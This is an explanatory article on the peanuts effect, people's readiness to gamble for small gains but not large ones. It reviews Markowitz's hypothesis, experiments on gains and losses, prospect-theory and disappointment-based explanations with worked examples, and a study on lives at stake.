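# The peanuts effect: why people take more risk when the stakes are small

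## What the peanuts effect is and how it was first shown

The peanuts effect is people's tendency to gamble more readily for small gains than for large ones when the odds stay the same. The name comes from the phrase "playing for peanuts", meaning playing for trivial sums. The economist Harry Markowitz described the pattern in 1952. Psychologists and economists still disagree about its cause.

Markowitz asked people to choose between a sure amount and a one-in-ten chance of getting ten times as much. According to Scholten and Read's *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, the choices ranged from 10 cents for sure or a 1/10 chance of $1 up to $1 million for sure or a 1/10 chance of $10 million. People preferred the chance of $1 to the sure 10 cents, but they preferred the sure $1 million to the chance of $10 million. The probability is the same in both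 choices, and only the stakes, meaning the size of the amounts, differ.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the first gamble, that is 1/10 × $1 plus 9/10 × $0, or 10 cents, the same as the sure amount. The last gamble has an expected value of $1 million, which also equals its sure amount. Someone who cared only about expected value would therefore have no reason to prefer either option in any of these questions.

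The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. A person is risk averse if their certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value, risk neutral if the two are equal, and risk seeking if it is above. Researchers compare gambles of different sizes using the relative risk premium, which is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, divided by the expected value. Suppose someone finds 15 cents exactly as good as a 1/10 chance of $1, and $400,000 exactly as good as a 1/10 chance of $10 million. Their relative risk premium for the small gamble is (10 − 15)/10, or −50 percent, so they are risk seeking. For the large gamble it is (1,000,000 − 400,000)/1,000,000, or 60 percent, so they are strongly risk averse.

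Markowitz's questions reveal only the sign of the premium. Anyone who takes the gamble has a certainty equivalent at or above the expected value, but the choice doesn't show how far above. To measure the size of the premium, an experimenter has to find the certainty equivalent, for instance by offering increasing sure amounts until the person stops preferring the gamble.

### Markowitz's curve

Markowitz also asked about losses and found the opposite pattern. People preferred a sure loss of 10 cents to a 1/10 chance of losing $1, which is risk aversion. But they preferred a 1/10 chance of losing $10 million to a sure loss of $1 million, which is risk seeking. Combined with the answers for gains, this gives a fourfold pattern of risk seeking for small gains and large losses, and risk aversion for large gains and small losses.

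Markowitz explained all four answers with the shape of one curve, now usually called a value function, which shows how much a gain or loss matters to a person. If v is this function and probabilities count at face value, as he assumed, a person prefers a 1/10 chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents when 1/10 × v($1) is greater than v(10 cents), that is, when a dollar matters more than ten times as much as a dime. So the curve must bend upward (be convex) over small gains. A person turns down the chance of $10 million when $10 million matters less than ten times as much as $1 million, so the curve must flatten out (be concave) over large gains. The pattern is reversed for losses, with the curve concave over small losses and convex over large ones. The curve therefore changes its bend three times, once among the gains, once among the losses and once at zero.

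*On the Contribution of the Markowitz Model of Utility* (Georgalos, Paya and Peel, 2018) gives a numerical version. It plots the value of a gain of g units as v(g) = 1 − e^(−0.0006g²), which bends upward until about 29 units and flattens beyond that. A person with this curve, offered Markowitz's choice between x for sure and a 1/10 chance of 10x, gambles when x is below about 13 and takes the sure amount when x is above it. The switch comes well before 29 because the prize is ten times the sure amount, and a prize of 130 is already far along the flat part of the curve. On the matching curve for losses, the bend changes at about 40 units, and the person switches from the sure loss to the gamble when the sure loss reaches about 19.

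Markowitz's main departure from earlier work was to set the zero point at the wealth a person is used to. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had proposed in 1948 that one wavy curve over total wealth could explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. But as Georgalos and colleagues point out, their curve also implied that a rich person whose fortune lay on the upward-bending stretch would stake a large part of it at unfair odds. Markowitz avoided this problem by measuring gains and losses from the person's customary wealth. He also made the curve steeper for losses than for gains, because people generally avoid bets in which they stand to win or lose the same amount.

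Markowitz had little evidence for the effect. Scholten and Read describe his evidence as an informal survey, while Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, call it a thought experiment. *Is human life worth peanuts?* (2018) credits Markowitz with noticing the effect first but says he did not study it experimentally.

### A weak form and a strong form

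The effect was named decades after it was first observed. The name seems to go back to Drazen Prelec and George Loewenstein, whose 1991 paper "Decision Making over Time and under Uncertainty" compared oddities in risky choice with oddities in people's willingness to wait for money. Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman later used the word "peanuts" in the title of their 2005 paper, which tested several explanations for the effect.

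Writers use the name for two findings. In the weak form, people take less risk as the stakes rise, though they may be risk averse at all stakes. In the strong form, they switch from risk seeking when the stakes are small to risk averse when they are large. Markowitz described the strong form, which is harder to explain because a theory has to explain why people seek risk at all, as well as why they stop as the stakes rise.

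The difference shows up in replications. *Comparing Incommensurable Quantities*, a 2026 paper with Chinese participants, reused dollar gambles from an earlier study. In that study, 59 percent of people gambled when the stakes were small and 16 percent when they were large, so the majority choice switched from the gamble to the safe option. In the replication, 41 percent gambled at small stakes and 25 percent at large ones. Gambling clearly fell, but most people already preferred the safe option at small stakes, so the group as a whole showed only the weak form.

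The design of a study also limits which form of the effect it can show. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data), offered some participants a choice between $1 for sure and a 10 percent chance of $10, and others a choice between $100 for sure and a 10 percent chance of $1,000. People were more risk averse in the larger bets. But each person saw only one size of bet, so the study cannot show that any individual would have switched. Showing that requires giving the same people the choice at several sizes.

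### The first experiments

The earliest systematic evidence that Scholten and Read found comes from John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker (1980), who used much longer odds than Markowitz. Each gamble had a 1 percent chance of paying out and the same expected value as its sure alternative. The sure amounts were $1, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, so the prizes ran from $100 to $1 million. As the amounts grew, the majority went from risk seeking to risk aversion for gains, and from risk aversion to risk seeking for losses. This is Markowitz's whole fourfold pattern, though choices were closer to an even split for losses.

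A 1 percent chance might be a special case, because a lottery ticket has an appeal of its own. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn varied the odds as well as the stakes in *Venture Theory* (1990). Their theory was that people start from the stated probability and adjust it by imagining other values it might take, and that the size of the payoff affects how much of this imagining they do. They ran three studies:

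| Study | Sure amounts | Chance of winning or losing in the gamble | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2, $200, $20,000 | 10%, 50%, 80% | hypothetical |
| Second | $1, $10,000 | 10%, 50%, 90% | hypothetical |
| Third | $0.10, $10 | 10%, 50%, 90% | real |

For gains, people chose the gamble less often as the stakes rose, at every probability. With a 50 or 80 percent chance of winning, the majority switched from risk seeking to risk aversion. With a 10 percent chance, the majority either switched or stayed risk seeking by a smaller margin. With a 90 percent chance, most people were already risk averse at small stakes and the majority grew as the stakes rose, so only the weak form of the effect appeared.

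The third study deserves particular attention. Its smallest one-in-ten gamble was Markowitz's opening question, 10 cents or a 1/10 chance of $1, and this time the experimenters paid. The shift away from the gamble appeared there too, although the sure amount rose only to $10. So the effect does not need imaginary fortunes, and a hundredfold increase within the range of pocket money is enough to bring it out. (How far answers about unpaid money can be trusted in general is a larger question, which comes up again below.)

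Scholten and Read gave Markowitz's own series of choices to members of an online panel run by the Yale School of Management. In their first experiment, 189 people chose between a sure amount and a 1/10 chance of ten times as much, with six sure amounts rising tenfold from 25 cents to $25,000. In the second, 255 other people chose between a sure amount and a 1/2 chance of twice as much, with seven sure amounts from 25 cents to $250,000. Everyone answered for both gains and losses. The choices were hypothetical, and participants entered a draw with a 1 in 50 chance of a $50 gift certificate regardless of what they chose.

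For gains, more people chose the sure amount with each increase in the stakes, and the majority moved from risk seeking to risk aversion in both experiments. The individual records are more informative because they show who switched. With one-in-ten gambles, 75 percent of the participants gambled at first, changed once to the sure amount and then stayed with it. With even odds, 60 percent did. Someone answering by coin toss would produce such a record only about 8 percent of the time over six choices, and about 5 percent over seven. The strong form of the effect therefore holds for most individuals in these samples and is not merely a result of averaging over different people.

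The fixed order of the questions may have influenced the answers, because people who see the amounts grow tenfold at each step may feel that they are expected to change their minds eventually. Scholten and Read checked this in a third experiment, in which 569 people answered both series and some saw all the questions in random order. Randomizing the order did not change their conclusions. The share of people who switched from risk seeking to risk aversion for gains was somewhat lower than before but still a majority, at 62 percent with one-in-ten gambles and 51 percent with even odds.

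Bouchouicha and Vieider measured certainty equivalents, which give both the size and the sign of the risk premium. Their first experiment covered gains and paid participants real money. Their second used hypothetical amounts so that it could include larger stakes and losses. In both experiments, relative risk aversion for gains rose with the stakes at every probability tested. At some probabilities, participants shifted from risk seeking to risk aversion, as Markowitz had predicted.

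### Losses

Losses show no comparable regularity. In Hogarth and Einhorn's first study, people facing a 10 percent chance of loss became less risk averse as the losses grew, as Markowitz would predict. At 50 percent, they went from risk seeking to risk aversion, the reverse of his prediction. In the second study, the level of risk seeking hardly changed with the stakes. With real money, people facing a 10 percent chance of loss also switched from risk seeking to risk aversion as the losses grew.

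Individual records from Scholten and Read's first two experiments show that people who behaved alike for gains behaved differently from one another when the same amounts became losses. This may explain why the averages are so unstable. The table gives each group as a percentage of the whole sample, and the totals slightly exceed 100 because of rounding.

| Behavior as the amounts grew | 1/10 gambles | Even-odds gambles |
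|---|---|---|
| *Switched from gamble to sure amount for gains, and for losses:* | | |
| switched from sure loss to gamble (Markowitz's pattern) | 12% | 4% |
| switched from gamble to sure loss | 12% | 22% |
| took the sure loss every time | 26% | 6% |
| gambled every time | 3% | 4% |
| went back and forth | 23% | 25% |
| *Did anything else for gains* | 25% | 40% |

Only about one person in eight showed Markowitz's full fourfold pattern with one-in-ten gambles, and about one in twenty-five did with even odds. When Scholten and Read assigned people whose answers switched back and forth to the consistent pattern they matched best, the shares rose to 20 and 7 percent, so the pattern Markowitz considered typical still described only a small minority.

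If some people switch toward the gamble while others switch away from it, the group totals can stay near an even split at every size of loss, and a reader might conclude that people hardly care which option they get. This probably explains part of the near-even split in choices that Hershey and Schoemaker saw. Real uncertainty may explain another part. Scholten and Read's participants took longer to choose between losses than between gains, especially those whose answers wavered.

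Careless answering is a less likely explanation for why people differed so much in how the size of a loss affected their choices. In the second and third experiments, participants also made a few choices about gaining or losing $100 with a probability of 5 or 95 percent. As a group, they showed the well-established pattern of seeking risk for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoiding it for likely gains and unlikely losses, so they could evidently answer questions about losses systematically. Because the effect of a loss's size varies so much from person to person, "the peanuts effect" is best kept as a name for the pattern in gains.

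### Are people not too cautious about small bets?

The idea that people take more risk when the stakes are small may seem backwards to readers who know some behavioral economics, because one of the field's best-known findings is that people turn down small bets on favorable terms. Many refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of clients of a US bank, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71 percent refused a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500, even though $500 is a small sum for people that wealthy.

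The best-known analysis of such refusals, economist Matthew Rabin's *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), showed that the standard explanation for caution cannot be why people refuse small bets. That explanation was that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. Take a person who judges every outcome by the total wealth it leaves, and who refuses the lose $10, win $11 bet at every level of wealth. For this person, gaining $11 matters no more than losing $10, so the average dollar gained matters at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar lost. Since the value of a dollar never rises with wealth, the eleventh dollar gained also matters at most 10/11 as much as the tenth dollar lost. Those two dollars lie $21 apart. The person would refuse the bet again when $21 richer, so the value of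 a dollar would fall by at least the same proportion over the next $21, and so on. After 43 such steps, at about $900 above current wealth, an extra dollar would matter less than 2 percent as much as it does now.

Nobody's interest in money falls that fast. When the value of a dollar shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step, even an infinite prize has a finite value, which some fairly modest loss will outweigh. In Rabin's most quoted example, which uses larger sums, a person who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse any even bet that risks $1,000, whatever the prize. Almost no one is that cautious, so something other than the declining value of wealth must explain why people refuse the small bets. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) extends the criticism to models in which people choose with some random error, and finds that predictions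 based on small-stakes choices go wrong in those models too.

Rabin's explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people judge outcomes as changes from their current position and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Mu and colleagues add that people who reject the lose $10, win $11 bet must also be considering it in isolation, because anyone who prefers more money to less and takes into account the other risks to their wealth should accept it once those risks are moderately large. For some common distributions of those risks, a standard deviation of $200 is enough.

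This removes most of the conflict with the peanuts effect. The bets that people refuse include a possible loss, whereas the worst outcome in Markowitz's gambles for gains is winning nothing. Most of Scholten and Read's participants preferred an even chance of 50 cents to a sure 25 cents, so the even odds in Rabin's examples are not what makes people cautious either. A person can gamble for that 50 cents and refuse to risk $10 of their own to win $11 without being inconsistent. Markowitz allowed for both kinds of behavior by assuming that people dislike evenly matched bets and like long shots at a dollar.

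Part of Rabin's argument also applies to gains. If people judged outcomes by their total wealth, an extra dollar would be worth almost the same to them whether the sum at stake was $1, $100 or even $1,000, so they should be close to risk neutral at all of these stakes. They would not prefer to gamble over cents, or become much more cautious as the stakes rose from a dollar to a few hundred. Whatever produces the peanuts effect must therefore act on the gains themselves, measured from the person's current position.

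## Explanations from the value of money and the weight given to chances

Prospect theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, offers an account based on gains themselves. They used a value function, v, as Markowitz had, but did not assume that people take probabilities at face value. They added a probability weight, w(p), the influence that a stated probability p has on the choice. If a 10 percent chance sways someone as much as an 18 percent chance ought to, its weight is 0.18. A chance p of winning y, and otherwise nothing, is then worth w(p) × v(y).

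In the usual version of the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little, and each extra dollar of gain matters less than the one before. This explains why Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found that people seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely. When a gain is unlikely, the extra weight on its small chance favors the gamble, while the value function, which flattens as gains grow, favors the sure amount. The peanuts effect would follow if the weighting mattered more at small stakes and the flattening mattered more at large ones. Whether that can happen depends on the exact shape of the value function.

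### Why the usual value function cannot produce the effect

Most researchers assume a power function, v(y) = yᵃ, with a between 0 and 1 so that the curve flattens. If c is the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning y, then cᵃ = w(p) × yᵃ. Taking the a-th root of both sides gives c = w(p)^(1/a) × y. For a given p, the certainty equivalent is therefore the same fraction of the prize, whatever the size of the prize.

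If the value of money follows a power function, prospect theory cannot produce even the weak form of the peanuts effect, because the relative risk premium is the same at all stakes. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of the theory's parameters from 166 papers. Its averages for gains imply an exponent of 0.67 and a weight of about 0.495 for a 50 percent chance. Someone with these parameters finds an even chance of £10 as good as a certain £3.50, and an even chance of £100,000 as good as a certain £35,000. The relative risk premium is 30 percent in both cases. Other exponents and weights would change this percentage, but none would make it rise with the stakes. Even so, 82 percent of the estimates in the meta-analysis rest on power functions.

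Scholten and Read worked out what the value function would have to look like instead. Take a choice between x for sure and a chance p of winning x/p, which has the same expected value. The sure amount is worth v(x) and the gamble is worth w(p) × v(x/p). The person gambles when the second is larger, which, after dividing both sides by v(x/p), means when

w(p) > v(x)/v(x/p).

The left side depends only on the odds. The right side is the value of the sure amount as a share of the value of the prize. For people to gamble at small stakes and stop at large ones, this share must be below w(p) when x is small and above it when x is large. With a power function, the share equals pᵃ for every x, so it cannot rise.

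The share rises if the value function has decreasing elasticity, meaning that multiplying an amount by a fixed factor raises its value by a smaller factor when the amount is large. For example, doubling $100 must raise its value by a smaller factor than doubling $1 does. This is a stronger requirement than flattening, because a power function can flatten too, but doubling the amount always multiplies its value by the same factor.

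### A worked example

A logarithmic function has the required property. Bouchouicha and Vieider fitted one to the data from their first experiment and obtained v(x) = ln(1 + 0.016x)/0.016, where x is in pounds. Their estimates also imply a weight of about 0.591 for a 50 percent chance.

Under this function £10 has a value of 9.28. An even chance of £10 is therefore worth 0.591 × 9.28, or 5.48, and the sure amount with a value of 5.48 is £5.73. That exceeds the expected value of £5, so the person is risk seeking. The same steps for larger prizes give:

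| Gamble | Expected value | v(sure half)/v(prize) | Certainty equivalent | Relative risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £10 | £5 | 0.519 | £5.73 | −15% |
| 50% chance of £60 | £30 | 0.583 | £30.50 | −2% |
| 50% chance of £200 | £100 | 0.666 | £83.40 | 17% |

When the prize reaches about £69, the ratio in the third column passes 0.591 and the person switches from gambling to taking the sure amount. The same curve and weight apply in every row, and together they produce the strong form of the effect.

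The logarithmic function also shows when only the weak form should appear. For very small amounts the curve is nearly straight, so the ratio v(x)/v(x/p) is close to p, and it rises toward 1 as the amounts grow. A person whose weight w(p) is above p will therefore gamble at small enough stakes and stop as the stakes rise, while a person whose weight is below p will never gamble but will become more risk averse. The second case fits Hogarth and Einhorn's studies, among others, in which people tended to be risk averse at every stake when the chance of winning was 90 percent.

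An exponential function, v(x) = (1 − e^(−μx))/μ, also has decreasing elasticity, but it approaches a maximum value. With Bouchouicha and Vieider's estimate of 0.005 for μ, a gain of £1,000 already has more than 99 percent of that maximum, so a person would hardly care whether the prize was £1,000 or £1 million. The logarithmic function keeps rising, and it fitted their data better than the exponential one. The power function fitted worst. In a model with probability weights, using it instead of assuming that value equals money improved the fit no more than chance would.

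### The trouble with even odds

The worked example depends on a weight above 0.5 for a 50 percent chance. Standard prospect theory puts the weight below 0.5, which implies that nobody should prefer an even-odds gamble to its expected value. Most of Scholten and Read's participants did prefer such gambles at small stakes, so Scholten and Read assumed that people overweight moderate probabilities as well as small ones. This assumption makes the theory fit the results, but the theory did not predict it.

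It is unclear how common such weights are. Imai and colleagues' figures imply an average of 0.495, which is almost exactly neutral, and individual studies fall on both sides of it. Bouchouicha and Vieider cite a survey of students in 30 countries, which found that high weights were normal in developing and middle-income countries. It also found that Britain, where Bouchouicha and Vieider ran their own experiments, was unusually tolerant of risk for a rich country.

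The method of measurement may also matter. Imai and colleagues found higher weights in studies that used choice lists, in which people compare a gamble with a column of sure amounts, than in studies that used single choices between two options. Bouchouicha and Vieider used lists. Because Imai and colleagues compared different studies, their finding cannot establish that the lists raised the weights. Lists also cannot be the whole explanation, since Scholten and Read asked for single choices and still saw people gamble at even odds.

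### Could the value function do all the work?

Markowitz's curve produces risk seeking without probability weights, so one might return to it to avoid the problems with those weights. Bouchouicha and Vieider tested this by checking whether one curve could fit their participants' answers about prizes of different sizes.

On average, their participants valued a 90 percent chance of £20 at £16.80, which is below its expected value of £18. If people take probabilities at face value, £16.80 must be worth 90 percent as much to them as £20, though it is only 84 percent as much money. The average value per pound must therefore fall between £16.80 and £20. But the same participants valued a 10 percent chance of £200 at £43, more than twice its expected value. So £43 must be worth only a tenth as much to them as £200, though it is over a fifth as much money, and the average value per pound must rise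 somewhere between those amounts. Markowitz's curve allows this average to rise and then fall, but not to fall and then rise again. Adding another bend to the curve would not solve the problem, because participants valued a 90 percent chance of £60 at about £47. The average would then have to fall again between £47 and £60, in nearly the same place where the £200 gambles require it to rise.

Probability weights easily explain these answers, since people can overweight the 10 percent chance and underweight the 90 percent chance. A model with probability weights and no value curve fitted better than Markowitz's curve with no weights, even when the prizes ran up to £100,000. In these experiments, changing the odds affected people's attitude to risk more than changing the stakes did.

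However, the test uses group averages, so a minority could still behave as Markowitz supposed. Georgalos and colleagues reanalyzed three data sets, including Scholten and Read's, with a model that allows for two kinds of people. In the best-fitting versions, between 23 and 48 percent of choices matched a Markowitz-type curve without probability weights, and the majority showed weighting. These percentages are a poor guide to how many people have a Markowitz curve, because they depend on the formula for the weights. When they used the formula from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper with one common type of value function, two of the three data sets yielded an upward-bending curve for everybody, including the people who distorted probabilities.

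### Do the weights themselves change with the stakes?

The explanations so far assume separability, which means that the weight given to a chance depends on its probability and not on the size of the outcomes. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) tested this assumption directly in *Rationality on the rise* and concluded that it is false.

They recruited 153 students in Beijing and measured certainty equivalents for 56 gambles, half framed as gains and half as losses. The small gambles had outcomes of 4 to 55 yuan and the large ones 65 to 950 yuan. These were substantial sums for the students, who had about 700 yuan a month to spend. Each student received real money for one small and one large gamble drawn at random. As the stakes rose, relative risk aversion for gains increased at every probability tested except 95 percent.

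To find out why, Fehr-Duda and colleagues estimated the value function and the weights separately for small and large gambles. They could distinguish value from weight because the same amount appeared in different roles. For example, 20 yuan was the better outcome in one gamble and the worse outcome in another, which helps to separate how much people value 20 yuan from the weight they give to any chance of getting it. For the value function, they used a power function whose exponent could differ between small and large stakes. A lower exponent at large stakes would have meant that the value of money explained the effect. Instead, the exponent rose slightly, from 0.467 at small stakes to 0.514 at large stakes, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

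The weights did change. Fehr-Duda and colleagues described them with the formula

w(p) = δpᵞ/(δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ),

where δ sets how high the weights are overall and γ sets how strongly they respond to the probability. The estimate of δ fell from 1.304 at small stakes to 0.980 at large ones. (The paper's text has 0.913 for the second number, but that does not match its own table, in which the drop is 0.324.) Together with a slight rise in γ, this lowers the weight on a 10 percent chance from about 0.39 to 0.30, and on a 50 percent chance from about 0.57 to 0.49. The weight on a 90 percent chance falls only from about 0.72 to 0.69. On this account, people are more cautious about large gains because they are less optimistic about winning them.

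The shift came entirely from the 73 percent of students who weighed probabilities unevenly. The other 27 percent chose almost as if they were calculating expected values, at both small and large stakes. This difference is not further evidence that the weights are responsible, because the 27 percent also had a nearly straight value function. Their steadiness would therefore also be expected if the value of money were responsible.

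If the result is right, prospect theory has a serious problem. An experimenter who measures someone's weights with small gambles could not use them to predict the same person's choices between large ones. The weights would also depend on the amount of money, when they are supposed to describe only how people react to chances. Hogarth and Einhorn had already built a link between weights and stakes into their own theory. Fehr-Duda and colleagues note that Tversky and Kahneman suspected one too, but doubted that including it was worth the added complexity.

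### The reply

Bouchouicha and Vieider suspected that the power function was the cause. Because its elasticity stays constant as amounts grow, people's growing caution must show up in the estimates some other way, most likely as lower weights. Using separate exponents for small and large gambles helps only a little, since elasticity is still constant within each group.

They had 45 students in Reading consider gambles with prizes of £10 to £200, and paid two of them, chosen at random, for one of their choices. They then estimated a single value function for all the prizes and checked whether the weights still differed between prizes below £60 and prizes of £60 or more. Their estimates imply these weights for a 50 percent chance:

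| Assumed value function | Weight at small stakes | Weight at large stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Bouchouicha and Vieider reproduced the Beijing result with the power function, but with the logarithmic function the difference was small and no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that the choice of formula can create an apparent failure of separability. It is weaker evidence that separability holds, because the margin of error was also larger with the logarithmic function and included a shift as large as the one they found with the exponential function. Fehr-Duda and colleagues had also found that the weights still fell with a more flexible value function, which combines the exponential and power forms. Bouchouicha and Vieider got the same result with that function, so their reply depends on the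 logarithmic form in particular.

In their second experiment, they asked 41 other students about hypothetical amounts from £200 to £100,000. With the logarithmic function, the shift in weights was again no longer significant when "large" meant more than £2,000. When "large" meant everything above £400, the shift remained significant, and the weight on a 50 percent chance fell from about 0.48 to 0.40. Responses to probability also became flatter at the larger stakes, whereas in Beijing they had become slightly steeper, so the weights changed differently in the two experiments even where they fell in both.

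The two logarithmic curves pose a harder problem for explanations based on the value of money. The number that sets how quickly the curve flattens was 0.016 per pound in the first experiment. In the second it was 1.223 per £100,000, or about 0.000012 per pound, roughly 1,300 times smaller. An even chance of £100,000 would be worth only £4,800 to someone with the first group's curve and weights, but about £35,400 to someone with the second group's. Neither the difference in participants nor one group's use of imaginary money is likely to account for a gap this large.

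This resembles Rabin's argument about small bets. A curve that bends enough to explain caution at £200 implies absurd caution at £100,000. The logarithmic function describes the effect well within each experiment, but people seem to flatten the curve over whatever range of amounts they are considering. If so, the curve is not a fixed fact about how much money matters to them. (The next section takes up the possibility that imprecise judgement of numbers produces both the curve and the weights.)

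### What the theory implies for losses

For losses, both parts of prospect theory have the opposite effect. Overweighting a small chance of a large loss favors paying the sure amount, and the flattening value function favors the gamble. If the value function for losses mirrors the one for gains and the weights are the same, anyone who switches from the gamble to the sure amount as the possible gains grow should switch from the sure amount to the gamble as the possible losses grow.

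Neither pair of experiments shows this. In Beijing, raising the stakes made people significantly more risk averse about losses at three probabilities and less so at one, with no clear difference at the other three. The weights for losses hardly changed. Bouchouicha and Vieider also found no consistent effect of stakes on losses, and their estimated value function for losses was close to a straight line. None of these losses was quite real, because Fehr-Duda and colleagues gave students money in advance to cover whatever they might lose, and Bouchouicha and Vieider asked about sums that few students could have lost.

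Scholten and Read tried to explain the variety by assuming that elasticity for losses decreases for some people and increases for others, and that some people give higher weights to chances than others do. These differences let the theory describe almost any pattern, but it also predicts what happens when the odds change. People overweight an even chance less than a one-in-ten chance, so moving to even odds should make gambling on a loss more attractive. Some people who had taken the sure loss only when it was small should now gamble every time. Some who had always taken the sure loss should now gamble when the loss is small but still take the sure loss when it is large.

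They tested this in their third experiment, where the same people faced both kinds of odds. Of those who switched between taking the sure loss only when it was small and always gambling, 86 percent switched in the predicted direction. So did 86 percent of those who switched between always taking the sure loss and taking it only when it was large. Still, the extended theory fit the choices of only 62 percent of participants at one-in-ten odds and 51 percent at even odds. Standard prospect theory, which predicts that at even odds people always take the sure gain and always gamble on the loss, fit the choices of 2 percent.

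## Explanations from disappointment and from imprecise judgement

People who gamble and win nothing may feel disappointed, and foreseeing that disappointment can influence their choice. In *Playing for peanuts* (2005), Weber and Chapman suggested that this could cause the peanuts effect. People expect little disappointment from losing a gamble for small change, so they take it. Kazumi Shimizu and Daisuke Udagawa express this reasoning in *Is human life worth peanuts?* as "Who cares if I lose? It's only a dime." When a gamble is for thousands of dollars, people expect losing to be much more disappointing, so they play safe.

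*Decision affect theory* (Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes regret, which comes from comparing choices, from disappointment, which comes from comparing states of the world. Suppose a person turns down a sure $1 for a 1/10 chance of $10, and loses. They are disappointed because the gamble could have paid $10, and they regret their choice because the sure option would have paid $1. A person who takes the sure $1 cannot be disappointed, but may feel regret if they learn that the gamble would have won.

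That last possibility makes regret a poor explanation for the peanuts effect. Suppose regret grows with the square of the amount missed. Gambling carries a 9/10 chance of missing $1, for an average regret of 0.9 × 1² = 0.9. Taking the sure amount carries a 1/10 chance of missing an extra $9, for an average of 0.1 × 9² = 8.1. Fear of regret therefore pushes people toward the gamble, and more strongly as the stakes rise, which is the opposite of the peanuts effect. But if people never find out what the rejected gamble would have paid, only those who gamble can feel regret, and regret then discourages gambling much as disappointment does.

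### How fast disappointment would have to grow

David Bell's 1985 model makes the idea of disappointment precise. People compare what they get with the gamble's expected value. Each dollar below it costs them an extra d dollars' worth of disappointment, and each dollar above it brings an extra e dollars' worth of elation. With a chance p of winning x, a loser falls px short and a winner comes out (1 − p)x ahead, so the gamble is worth

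px + p × e(1 − p)x − (1 − p) × d × px = px[1 − (d − e)(1 − p)].

The relative risk premium is (d − e)(1 − p), which does not depend on x. With d = 0.5 and e = 0.2, an even-odds gamble has a premium of 15 percent whether the prize is $2 or $2 million. Disappointment that grows in proportion to the shortfall therefore cannot produce even the weak form of the effect.

Now let disappointment grow faster, so that falling s dollars short costs 0.01 × s² dollars' worth of disappointment. The premium becomes (1 − p)(0.01px − e), which rises with the prize. Without elation it is positive at every stake, because disappointment can only make a gamble worse than its expected value. Something else has to produce risk seeking, and elation of 20 cents per dollar is enough. For even odds:

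| Prize | Expected value | Average elation | Average disappointment | Worth of the gamble | Relative risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.005 | $1.095 | −9.5% |
| $40 | $20 | $2 | $2 | $20 | 0% |
| $100 | $50 | $5 | $12.50 | $42.50 | 15% |
| $400 | $200 | $20 | $200 | $20 | 90% |

This is the strong form, with a switch at an expected value of $20. Overweighting the chance of winning could replace elation in the explanation. Someone who treats a 10 percent chance of $1 as an 18 percent chance values it at 18 cents before allowing for disappointment, so the gamble could still be worth more than 10 cents to them afterward.

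The model also accounts for choices in which neither option is certain. Weber and Chapman offered people a 25 percent chance of $2 or a 50 percent chance of $1, then repeated the choice with prizes of $2,000 and $1,000. The share choosing the riskier option fell from 59 percent with the small prizes to 16 percent with the large ones. A liking for certainty cannot explain that fall, since neither option was certain. The two gambles have equal expected values, but the riskier one fails more often, so in the model both elation and disappointment affect it more. This makes it the more attractive gamble when prizes are small and elation dominates, but not when prizes are large and disappointment dominates.

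The model predicts a smaller effect when the two chances are closer together. This roughly fits Weber and Chapman's finding of no effect when one chance was 1.25 times the other, but the effect also seemed to reverse at some probabilities, which does not fit the model.

The last row of the table shows a problem with the formula, which implies that the gamble is worth nothing at a prize of $440 and that the person would pay to avoid a free chance of winning more than that. To avoid this, disappointment would have to grow quickly over small sums and then slow down, but the theory doesn't specify the sum at which it slows. Measurements of people's feelings could settle this. Mellers and colleagues point out that theories of regret and disappointment assume these emotions without measuring them. In their own experiment, people played gambles one at a time, learned the outcomes and then reported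 how they felt.

Losses also test the disappointment explanation. Someone facing a chance p of losing x is disappointed if the loss happens, because they had expected to lose only px on average. If disappointment grows faster than the sums involved, people should become more risk averse as losses grow, switching from the gamble to the sure loss. Some of Scholten and Read's participants made this switch while also showing the peanuts effect for gains. Disappointment might explain their choices, but it cannot explain the choices of people who switched from the sure loss to the gamble as losses grew.

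### Lives and bottles of wine

Shimizu and Udagawa asked whether the effect extends to stakes other than money. In 2011, 1,049 people in Japan considered two plans for a group of patients. Plan A was sure to cure a third of them, and Plan B had a one-third chance of curing them all. The group was 600 people, six people, six friends or a family of six, and the outcomes were described either as lives saved or as lives lost. Each participant saw one version and rated the plans on a six-point scale. The table gives the share who leaned toward the gamble:

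| Group | Described as lives saved | Described as lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| 600 people | 28% | 41% |
| Six people | 37% | 52% |
| Six friends | 39% | 55% |
| Family of six | 42% | 60% |

People gambled more for six strangers than for 600, which looks like the peanuts effect. But they gambled most for their families, whose lives presumably mattered most to them. The difference between family and strangers was statistically significant, though the one between friends and strangers was too small to be reliable. If people avoid gambles that could end in great disappointment, they should have been most cautious with their families.

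Shimizu and Udagawa suggest that fairness may explain the result, since Plan A saves two family members and lets four die, while Plan B gives everyone the same chance of surviving. The experiment is a weak test of disappointment over money because its "safe" plan includes four certain deaths, whereas a sure $1,000 leaves nothing to be disappointed about.

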